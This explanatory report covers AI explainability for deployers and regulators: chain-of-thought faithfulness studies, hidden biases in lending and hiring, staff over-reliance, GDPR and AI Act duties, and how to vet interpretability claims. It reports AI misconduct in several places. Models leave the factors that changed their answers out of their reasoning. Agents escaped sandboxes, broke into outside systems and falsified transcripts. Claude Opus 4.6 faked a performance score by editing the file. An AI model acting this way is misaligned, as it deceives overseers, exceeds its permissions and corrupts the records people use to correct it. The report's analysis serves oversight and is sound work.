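Many products now offer a chain of thought as the explanation for an answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested how often this text mentions something that changed the answer. Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a certain answer was correct. When a hint led the models to switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

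Claude usually didn't mention the hint when it had changed the answer. The percentages cover only those cases, so they don't mean that 75% of Claude's reasoning was false. The incomplete reasoning also tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation may still leave out a factor that decided the result.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models mentioned the hint in 70% of the cases where it changed their answer, with a range from 40% to 90%. Larger models were not clearly better. The kind of hint made a big difference:

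| What the hint claimed | How often the reasoning mentioned it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this answer was right | 53.9% |
| Hidden data about the question gave this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

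The models' reasoning mentioned hints that involved breaking rules more often than it mentioned social pressure. An overseer looking for obvious cheating may therefore learn more from the reasoning than a manager who wants to know whether the model just agreed with the boss.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in this test, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young gives several possible reasons, including more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of mentioning a hint. The scoring method alone can make a large difference. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. A supplier that reports its model's reasoning as "83% faithful" could have got 70% from the same answers with a different scoring method.

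The text that customers see can be much less complete than the reasoning behind it. In a rougher keyword check, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An applicant who receives only the final answer may miss a factor that the lender could find in the reasoning, if it kept a record of it.

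Multiple-choice tests with planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning without them. Models that now read email and search company files can pick up cues in less obvious ways. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 downloadable models information about a user's preferences, such as political views. They put the same text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model had apparently used.

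When an answer followed the user's preference, every model was less likely to write that it was tailoring the answer if it had learned the preference from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models also disclosed the tailoring less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably increase disclosure. A recruiter whose assistant reads a manager's old messages before ranking candidates therefore can't count on the assistant's reasoning to reveal that the ranking followed the manager's preferences.

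### Whether leaving something out makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to these tests in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that any readable account must leave out most of a model's computation, so an incomplete explanation is not necessarily unfaithful. Some reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. In some settings, models mentioned the hint up to 90% of the time when they could use more computation. Hints could also affect the answer through the written reasoning even when that reasoning didn't explicitly mention them.

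Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite side in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, and they don't expect the text to describe every internal step, but they require it to include every factor that was critical to the result. They also describe a different fault. A model solving a geometry problem writes that one side of a triangle is 16, then uses the correct length of 13 without mentioning the change. The answer is right, but it doesn't follow from the written steps.

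For someone who has to give reasons for a decision, what an explanation leaves out matters more than how "faithful" is defined. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a missing hint doesn't prove the rest of the reasoning false, but a rejected loan applicant hasn't learned why the lender said no if the explanation omits a factor that changed the result.

Researchers often treat a model's chain of thought as a record of its reasoning. Barez and colleagues had an AI model classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and in 21.7% of them a central claim depended on the text matching the internal reasoning of the model that wrote it. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers. A hospital that reads "the system explains its diagnosis" in a published paper should therefore look for a test of the explanations, because peer reviewers may not have asked for one.

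### Reasons that models leave out of loan and hiring decisions

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for lenders and employers. The researchers asked seven language models to decide on loan applications, job candidates and university applicants. An AI model suggested factors that might affect the decisions, then wrote pairs of applications that differed in only one factor. The researchers looked for factors that changed decisions but that the seven models cited in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

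In one pair of loan applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, saying the applicant's debt was too high for their income. It approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same level of debt. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, and neither cites religion. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

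That effect amounts to about 37 decisions in every 1,000. A loan officer reading explanations one at a time would be very unlikely to notice it. The researchers also found other factors that the explanations didn't mention. In hiring, five of the seven models favoured women, typically by 3 to 5 points. Two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in formal English.

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any consistent effect on decisions, whether or not it is unfair. The AI-written pairs may also have differed in unintended ways, although the researchers rejected 42% of the proposed factors for this reason. As a check, they instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide it, and their method detected 85% of these planted biases. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may behave differently, but a lender can run the same kind of test on the model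 it uses now.

A factor can still bias a decision when the model's explanation mentions it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about race and gender much more often than the other models, and in some loan decisions it called such details "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Only a paired test can show whether those details affected the decisions.

A deployer can check a single explanation in a similar way. Suppose a language model refuses a loan and gives late payments as the reason. Staff can remove the late payments from the application, leave everything else the same, and run it several times, since the model's answers can vary. They can then restore the late payments and change something the explanation didn't mention, such as the applicant's name.

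If changing the name changes the decision, the explanation left out something important. If removing the late payments doesn't change the decision, the explanation may still be accurate, because the applicant's debt alone could be enough for a refusal. Staff would then have to change both the late payments and the debt to test the explanation. This check takes little effort compared with the harm of wrongly refusing a mortgage, and it doesn't require access to the model's internals.

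### Why explanations can raise accuracy and hide mistakes

An accurate explanation is useful to staff only if it helps them decide. Researchers use "over-reliance" for accepting an AI's advice when it is wrong, and "under-reliance" for rejecting it when it is right. Accuracy can improve while over-reliance gets worse. In this invented example, a hospital's staff make 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the AI's advice is right in 80 of them:

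| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that staff accept (out of 80) | 60 | 76 |
| Wrong advice that staff reject (out of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 70 | 80 |

With explanations, the staff make ten more correct decisions but catch six fewer of the AI's mistakes. The hospital could also have got 80 correct decisions by following the AI every time. If the hospital employs these staff specifically to catch mistakes, the explanations have made them worse at their job.

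*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports that in many earlier studies, people who used an AI with explanations did worse than the AI alone. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI and its explanations. The AI alone was right 87% of the time.

They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding highlighted words as an explanation did not improve on that, with 88% right.

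The average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This pattern didn't appear on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could easily see the AI's mistakes there.

Satisfaction surveys wouldn't have revealed the problem. Of the participants who saw expert-written explanations for the beer reviews, 70% called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but the first group was no more accurate. A supplier's report that users like its explanations therefore doesn't show that those users make better decisions.

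Technical training doesn't reliably protect people from being misled by explanations. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists misunderstood leading interpretability tools and couldn't use them effectively to find faults in models. Bansal and colleagues cite evidence that explanations can lead data scientists to trust a model too much when deciding whether to deploy it.

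### What larger reviews found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference, and the researchers suggested that the field should pay less attention to explanations.

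Their newer review, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers about generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. This time, though, people gained more from the AI when it gave an explanation. The result is unlikely to be chance alone (p = 0.002), so "explanations make no difference" is no longer a safe summary of the research.

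The new result doesn't show that explanations caused the larger gains, and Vaccaro and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory. Experiments with explanations may also have used better AI or easier tasks. The researchers measured the gain against people working alone, so it could come partly from people accepting more advice from an AI that is usually right, as in the invented hospital. AI agents did most of the review, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

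### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Some experiments have found that explanations do help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of being right. If checking the explanation takes as long as doing the task, many will accept the AI's answer without checking.

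In one study, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, explanations didn't reduce how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. On harder mazes they did, because checking the suggested route was much less work than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanations were easier to understand and when they could earn more for being right.

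Anyone can see whether a route through a maze crosses a wall, but few medical or lending decisions are so easy to verify. A deployer can still favor explanations that people can check. A score such as "Payment history: −17.5" gives a loan officer nothing to check, but the officer can compare "missed payments in March and April" with the bank records. If the records show no missed payments, the officer has found a mistake.

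Another approach is to make people think before they see the AI's answer. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, participants made their own estimate first, and those who saw a formula were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe other research in which measures such as a forced wait made people accept wrong advice less often, but also made them accept right advice less often.

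Expertise may help, but perhaps not with every kind of explanation. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about teaching. When the AI was wrong and participants saw only its answer, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and members of the public 75.5%. When participants saw written reasoning without highlighting, there was no significant difference between the groups. Even a 66% error rate would be alarming if the tutors' job was to catch the AI's mistakes.

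Most of this evidence comes from people with less at stake than a doctor or loan officer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used crowd workers or other non-specialists. About a third simulated the AI instead of using a real one. These studies give good reason to doubt a supplier's promise that explanations will keep staff alert, but they don't show how a particular hospital's radiologists will behave.

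### Try the explanations on your own staff

Before buying, a deployer can run a small experiment to test whether explanations help staff catch the AI's mistakes. The experiment needs past cases where the right answer is now known, including many that the AI gets wrong. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a random sample of 200 cases will contain only about ten mistakes, which is too few to show whether explanations help. A set with 50 mistakes and 150 correct answers would be more informative, although staff may become more suspicious than usual if they notice how often the AI is wrong.

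The deployer can then split the staff at random into two groups. One group sees the AI's answer and its confidence, and the other also sees the explanation. Both should work under normal time pressure, because people who have ten minutes for each case may check explanations they would otherwise ignore. The deployer should count separately how often each group accepts wrong answers and how often it rejects correct ones.

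Suppose that without explanations, staff catch 30 of the 50 mistakes and wrongly reject 30 correct answers. With explanations, they catch 20 mistakes and wrongly reject 15 correct answers. In normal use, with 50 mistakes in every 1,000 cases, the explanations would let about 10 more mistakes through and prevent about 95 wrong rejections. A shop recommending products would probably accept that trade, but a cancer clinic might not if each mistake is a missed tumour and each wrong rejection only means a second scan.

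## Compare the claim with what the law asks for

Even if a trial like this shows that explanations help a lender's staff, the lender may still owe something different to the applicants it turns down. Suppose its supplier has identified thousands of features in a credit model and shown that switching some of them off changes the scores. The research could be excellent, but a rejected applicant wants to know which facts counted against them and can't learn that from a list of features.

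Laws on automated decisions mostly require that the person affected gets reasons, that the buyer gets documents, and that staff can overrule the system. They seldom require an account of a model's internals. When a supplier says that an interpretability method makes its model "compliant", a buyer should ask which legal duty the supplier means and who is entitled to information under it.

### A refused phone contract

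In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer whom the courts call CK. It did so because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Dun & Bradstreet gave CK a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. It also told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The company argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more.

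An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019. The authority enforcing the ruling then decided that the company had already done enough, although the company had given CK nothing new. CK went to court again, and a court-appointed expert listed what she should receive, including the formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and a year of other scores so that she could check the calculation.

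The Austrian court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the GDPR required. The Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that people have a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. So even a complete map of a credit model's circuits, if anyone could produce one, would not be a sufficient explanation for CK, though it might help the company write one.

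The Court suggested that, for an assessment like this one, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to give CK a much simpler explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed for a lender. An invented example reads: "We used your age, address and payment record. With the same age and payment record but an address in another district, you would have passed." The company can work this out by changing the data and running the model again. CK could then challenge the use of her address, which serves the right's main purpose of letting people contest such decisions.

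The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), points out that the Court doesn't decide the dispute itself. The Court gave the Austrian court the option of a counterfactual, so a company shouldn't assume that one counterfactual sentence will always be enough.

The words "actually applied" also matter. The Court held that if the real assessment differed from the favourable score CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it reached the real result. The judges did not discuss SHAP or chains of thought, but a plausible explanation unrelated to the model's decision would seem to fail for the same reason. A lender can prepare for a challenge by keeping the applicant's data, the version of the model it used, and the results of the reruns behind each explanation.

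### "Too complex" and "too secret"

The Court also held that complex calculations don't excuse a company from the duty. A lender still has to explain its decision even if nobody can fully explain its neural network. If it can't find reliable reasons even by changing the data and rerunning the model, the sensible course is to use a different model for that decision.

An algorithm's complexity limits what people can demand to know about it. The Court cited official guidelines that don't necessarily require a company to disclose its full algorithm or give a complex explanation of it. So saying that the GDPR bans neural networks because researchers can't fully explain them would overstate the law.

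A company that claims trade secrecy has to show the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when access would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. In the EU, a company therefore can't refuse just because it worries about revealing its "secret sauce", the reason Farahany gave for companies avoiding counterfactuals.

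The right in this ruling applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a loan officer makes the decision and uses the model's score as one consideration, the applicant may have to rely on another law.

### What the AI Act requires of suppliers

The EU's AI Act puts its most detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and access to essential services. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed many of these duties. The reasons given in its preamble, late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, are unrelated to whether people can explain AI models.

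| Duty | Date it applies from |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models must document them | 2 August 2025 |
| Deployers must explain certain decisions to the people affected (Article 86) | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is unclear |
| Suppliers must provide instructions and make human oversight possible (Articles 13 and 14), for uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
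| The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Some products may never come under the postponed rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company buying a recruitment tool in early 2027 should therefore have the contract require the supplier to provide the information it needs.

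Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". Interpreting an output can be much simpler than interpreting a model, so meeting this requirement may not take interpretability research. A recruiter might only need to know that a score of 70 means about seven in ten similar candidates passed their probation.

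The instructions must state how accurate the system is and what could make it less accurate. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". A supplier with careful test results and no interpretability research could be much closer to meeting Article 13 than one with an impressive map of features and no accuracy figures. The article doesn't define how transparent a system must be, so a supplier of an opaque system can't safely assume that "where applicable" lets it leave out explanations altogether.

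### What oversight requires of staff

*Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output correctly, and override that output or stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what might help them interpret the output.

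Some safeguards need no explanation of the model. When a remote biometric system such as facial recognition identifies someone, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Under Article 14, overseers should also stay aware that they may rely on a system too much, so a staff trial is more relevant evidence than a demonstration of the explanations. In some of Bansal and colleagues' experiments, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers. A supplier that offers similar explanations as its main oversight measure could make compliance harder. A deployer would have better evidence if it could show how many of the AI's mistakes its staff caught and how often they overruled it in normal use.

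The researcher Cornelia Kutterer gives the opposing argument in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. She says training staff and having them second-guess a system will be difficult if nobody can understand how it makes decisions, and that the Act may push developers to research this more. Her objection is strongest where staff have no other way to check an answer. A loan officer can compare the system's reason with bank records, while a radiologist may have only their own reading of the scan.

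Deployers already have a related duty to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened that duty, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), companies don't have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding. A certificate from an AI course therefore doesn't show that an employee can catch a model's mistakes.

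### Whether the AI Act's right to an explanation has begun

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even when a person makes the final decision. Someone can ask about the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

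An employer might tell a rejected candidate that software ranked 200 applicants by experience and test results, that a recruiter read only the top 20 applications, and that a low test score put the candidate in 34th place. This explanation describes the software's role and the main reason for the result without mentioning anything inside the model. To make sure the explanation is true, the employer should check that a higher test score would have moved the candidate up.

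artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, a page on a website that follows the law, gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date. The Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk but not Article 86 itself. A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply in December 2027, and that the exemption for older systems supports this reading. A rejected candidate could reply that legislators postponed other parts of the Act by name and left this one alone.

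Both arguments are reasonable, so an adviser shouldn't tell a board with certainty that the right is or isn't in force. An employer loses little by preparing explanations now, especially since the GDPR already covers its fully automated decisions.

How much an explanation must contain is also open to dispute. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling should guide Article 86, because both laws use the word "meaningful" and both are meant to help people exercise their rights. BEUC also wants explanations to show whether a company broke the AI Act, for instance by using biased data or failing to supervise the system.

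The last demand goes further than the text of Article 86, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC wrote the paper while campaigning for official guidelines, so the paper is a better guide to what consumer groups may argue than to what courts will decide. BEUC does accept that Article 86 doesn't apply where the GDPR already provides an explanation.

Article 86 also covers only some of the uses listed in one annex of the Act. For example, it may not give a patient the right to an explanation from a hospital whose diagnostic software is regulated as a medical device.

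### General-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. According to the law firm Reed Smith, enforcement formally began on 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

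"Transparency" here mainly means documentation. Article 53 of the Act requires developers to record how they trained and tested a model, and to give companies that build on it enough information to understand what it can and can't do. Test results and known weaknesses are good evidence for this purpose, and even a good paper on the model's features could not replace them.

Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, and evidence from a model's internals can be directly relevant to this. When Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, the results helped show how far to trust the model's behavioural tests. A regulator assessing such a model would have good reason to ask for these results and those for the unrelated patterns that Anthropic used as a control.

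The Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office the power to order companies to provide access to some AI systems and "explanations relating to" them. The power covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The office can also appoint independent experts and auditors. A developer that called its model a black box could have to tell technically trained people exactly what it does and doesn't know about the model.

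Companies can be fined for giving the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, so exaggeration is riskier there than in a company post. The claim "Our monitoring shows what the model is thinking" would be hard to defend if the monitor missed 40% of planted faults. A developer would be safer reporting the 40% miss rate and explaining how it planted the faults.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

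US lenders that refuse credit generally have to give the applicant specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires this, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that lenders must give the reasons for their decisions even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. Using another company's model doesn't free a lender from the Act either, according to a commentary on JD Supra, a website for legal analysis.

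A second circular, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), covered the bureau's sample forms, which list common reasons for a refusal. Under it, lenders using AI could not tick the closest reason on the form if it wasn't the real one.

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with another on algorithmic scores in hiring, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. A supplier that presents the first two as current US requirements is relying on old information.

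US lenders still have to explain decisions made with AI, because the circular only gave the bureau's reading of the law, and withdrawing it didn't repeal the law. The circular was one of 67 guidance documents the bureau withdrew at once. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the bureau reasoned that even lawful guidance should return only if it is necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. That policy covers guidance in general, so it doesn't show that the bureau now accepts complexity as an excuse. The day after the withdrawal, the National Consumer Law Center published a note on the documents' "continued vitality".

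The bureau may be less likely to pursue a lender over this than it was in 2022, but a lender that relied on the withdrawal would be betting on how courts and future officials read the Act. The lender's lawyers should check the current text of Regulation B. The lender also needs evidence that the reasons in its notices are the ones that lowered the applicant's score.

A counterfactual that might satisfy the GDPR may not be enough for a US notice. "You would have been approved with an income of $60,000" describes one change that would have led to approval, but the main reason for the refusal might have been the applicant's debts. SHAP can rank the reasons, but other methods may rank them differently, so the lender should check the top ones by changing those facts and rerunning the model.

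### How policy documents describe interpretability

Legislators also read about interpretability in proposals for new rules and funding. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo by one of its policy fellows, recommends that the US government fund interpretability research, work with companies to examine high-stakes systems, and favor interpretable AI in its purchasing.

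The memo calls interpretability "the AI equivalent of an MRI", a phrase it takes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The comparison conveys the aim of the research but suggests a more dependable tool than researchers have. Doctors know much about what an MRI scan can detect and miss, but researchers seldom know this about an interpretability method. Even brain scans can mislead, as when an fMRI analysis appeared to show brain activity in a dead salmon.

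The memo also reports that "AI companies" expect to need 5–10 years to understand model internals reliably, but the only source it cites is an essay by Amodei. A legislator shouldn't plan a law around one executive's forecast from 2025.

The memo describes three practical uses: correcting outdated facts in a model, making it forget dangerous or secret information, and blocking jailbreaks. It mostly says that interpretability "could" help, and notes that current methods for the first two can make a model perform worse. It may understate progress on jailbreaks by presenting it as a future breakthrough. In Google DeepMind's 2025 tests, an ordinary probe was already very good at spotting jailbreaks.

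The memo's proposal on government purchasing is the hardest to put into practice. Agencies would count a lack of understanding against a system when they compare bids, but according to the memo, there is no agreed way to rank systems by interpretability. Suppose one company offers a points system that staff can work out by hand, and another a neural network with 10,000 labelled features. Both can call their product interpretable, but only the first lets an official follow a whole decision. Until there is a reliable ranking, an agency could ask bidders to explain the same 50 past decisions and then test the explanations.

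Other policy documents assume that the law already requires more understanding than it usually does. A US Senate roadmap for AI policy warned that opaque systems may be unacceptable where the law requires "a clear understanding of how an automated system operates". The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *On AI "Black Boxes"* quotes this passage and objects that neural networks may never be perfectly explainable, because developers train them instead of designing each part. It argues that rules requiring perfect explanations "are unlikely to age well".

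That is a sound warning to anyone drafting such a rule, but not a good argument against the duties described here. CK could receive a useful explanation without anyone understanding every part of the model that assessed her. The essay itself forecasts that engineers will make neural networks fairly predictable, and a regulator can test a system's predictability by running it on cases with known answers.

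The International AI Safety Report 2026 is easier to defend than the MRI comparison because it simply lists monitors of internal computation and monitors of written reasoning as separate safeguards. A legislator can support research on both without assuming that either is reliable enough to require by law. A bill that required developers to monitor internal computation would need to specify what the monitor must detect and how many failures it may miss. Otherwise, a developer could comply by installing a probe that never raises an alarm.

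## Decide what the claim changes and record why

A claim can be true, well supported and relevant to a legal duty without affecting what an organisation should do next. An organisation can test this by writing down what it would do if the claim were true and what it would do if it were false. A hospital whose radiologists will check every scan either way has little reason to spend another week studying the supplier's heat maps. If the hospital plans to drop the second reading of scans, it needs evidence about missed tumours.

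*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* asks researchers to apply a similar test to their own work. It calls research actionable if the work leads people to make decisions outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have made. Papers differ in how precisely they describe the action and how well they test it. A claim such as "could inform safety research" scores low on both. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who criticised them for not being actionable enough.

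Under the proposal's checklist, researchers should name the problem they want to solve and who could act on the result, then try the action themselves on large models and realistic data. They should also show that the action works better than ordinary methods such as prompting, without damaging the model's other abilities. The right output depends on the audience. A list of neurons is little use to a doctor, who needs an explanation in clinical terms, or to an auditor, who needs a summary of the whole system.

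Some researchers object that nobody can predict which discoveries will be useful. The proposal allows for this by not requiring every study to have an immediate use. A research funder can reasonably pay for work that changes no decision today, but a company about to rely on a tool can't wait for the research to become useful.

### What each kind of claim justifies

| Claim | What it can justify | What it does not justify | Next question |
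|---|---|---|---|
| "We found the model's deception pattern" | A trial of the pattern as an alarm | Saying that the model is, or isn't, deceptive | Does it work on new cases and beat a simple probe? |
| "Changing this pattern changes the behaviour" | More research, or an experimental fix | Relying on the edit to control a live system | How often did it work, and what else changed? |
| "We removed the dangerous knowledge" | Tests of whether someone can bring it back | Dropping other safeguards | Did you check the model's internals as well as its answers? |
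| "Our monitor is 99% accurate" | A trial on your own cases | Automatic blocking, or fewer reviewers | What are the detection and false-alarm rates at the setting we would use? |
| "Our audit found no hidden goals" | A lower estimate of the risk | Calling the model safe | What share of planted faults did the audit find? |
| "The system explains its decisions" | A test of the explanations with staff | Giving them to customers as the real reasons | Does the decision change when the stated reason changes? |
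| "Nobody can explain this model" | Extra testing, or a simpler model | Refusing to give reasons or test results | What can you tell us about its errors? |

Looking inside a model can reveal dangerous knowledge that its answers don't show. Developers use "unlearning" methods to make a model forget hazardous material, then check that the model scores badly on questions about that material. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Someone might be able to recover hidden knowledge, so a low score isn't enough reason to release a model without other protections.

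### Who can see inside the model

A company that uses a closed model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, can see the text it sends and receives but not the model's parameters or activations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* points out that most interpretability methods need direct access to both, while many of the powerful models that people worry about are closed. The company therefore has to rely on the developer's report, find an outside evaluator with better access, or use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and examine.

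Developers know their models best but have an interest in selling them. Outside evaluators have less reason to overstate a model's merits, but they can only assess what they see. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes the investigation by two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

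The agents had also looked for ways to falsify or delete transcripts, and METR found that they had done so to parts of about 7% of those it evaluated. METR called these changes small but couldn't rule out better forgeries that it had missed. Henry, who favours reading models' internals, found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report. A customer who sees an outside evaluator's name on a report should check what the evaluator had access to.

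METR has broader terms for its investigation of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. The agreement proved useful before METR had published anything. While collecting material for METR, Anthropic found transcripts of tests with internet access that its first search had missed, and these contained the fourth incident.

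An open-weight model gives the deployer the most freedom. Anthropic has published code for the J-lens that works on such models, so a bank with capable engineers could try it without asking permission. But if the bank found a clear "fraud" signal in an open model, it could not conclude anything definite about the closed model in its call centre.

### Choosing a supplier

Suppose one supplier's system misses 4% of fraudulent payments and a rival's misses 7%, with the same number of false alarms, but the rival also offers an impressive map of its model's features. A bank should normally choose the first system, because the map doesn't make up for the additional fraud the rival's system misses. Interpretability is a good reason to choose a supplier when it meets a need the bank has, such as finding the cause of errors quickly enough to fix them.

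There is less evidence from ordinary deployers than from laboratories. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* gives one example, a system by Prenosil and colleagues (2025) that extracts clinical data by combining GPT-4 with rules people can read. Radiologists can therefore check how the system reached a result, which, according to the paper, lets them use AI confidently while keeping oversight. This benefit comes from the system's design, since nobody had to interpret GPT-4's activations. A hospital would still want to know whether radiologists made fewer mistakes when using the system.

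Whatever the supplier promises in a meeting should also be in the contract. A buyer can ask for:

- the study behind each claim about interpretability, including the model version, the number of cases and the comparison with a simpler method
- detection and false-alarm rates at the setting the buyer will use, and a trial on the buyer's own cases
- notice before the supplier changes the model, and new test results afterwards, since a probe trained on one version's activations may not work on the next
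- records of inputs, outputs, actions and alarms for a fixed period, within the limits of privacy law
- after a serious incident, access for an independent evaluator to the records, the staff and the exact model involved
- prompt notice if the supplier corrects or withdraws a claim
- the right to leave without penalty if the tool performs below an agreed level.

The OpenAI investigation shows that without the exact model, investigators can't rerun the events or look at the activations, even if their contract is otherwise good. A small company probably can't negotiate all these terms with a large laboratory, but it can still ask the model's reseller for them, and give the system fewer permissions where it gets no answer.

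### Approving a launch

During its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the file that held the score instead of improving the system. The J-lens list contained "manipulation" while the model typed the false values, and "realistic" when it decided to make the edit. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the data look plausible.

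Anyone who compared the file before and after the model's edit could have seen the false scores, so the J-lens wasn't needed to catch the model. It added evidence about whether the model had misunderstood the task or was faking the result. The edit alone would give a company good reason to delay a decision to let the model write its financial reports. Anthropic reported the case in a post introducing the J-lens, its own tool, and gave no miss rate for it.

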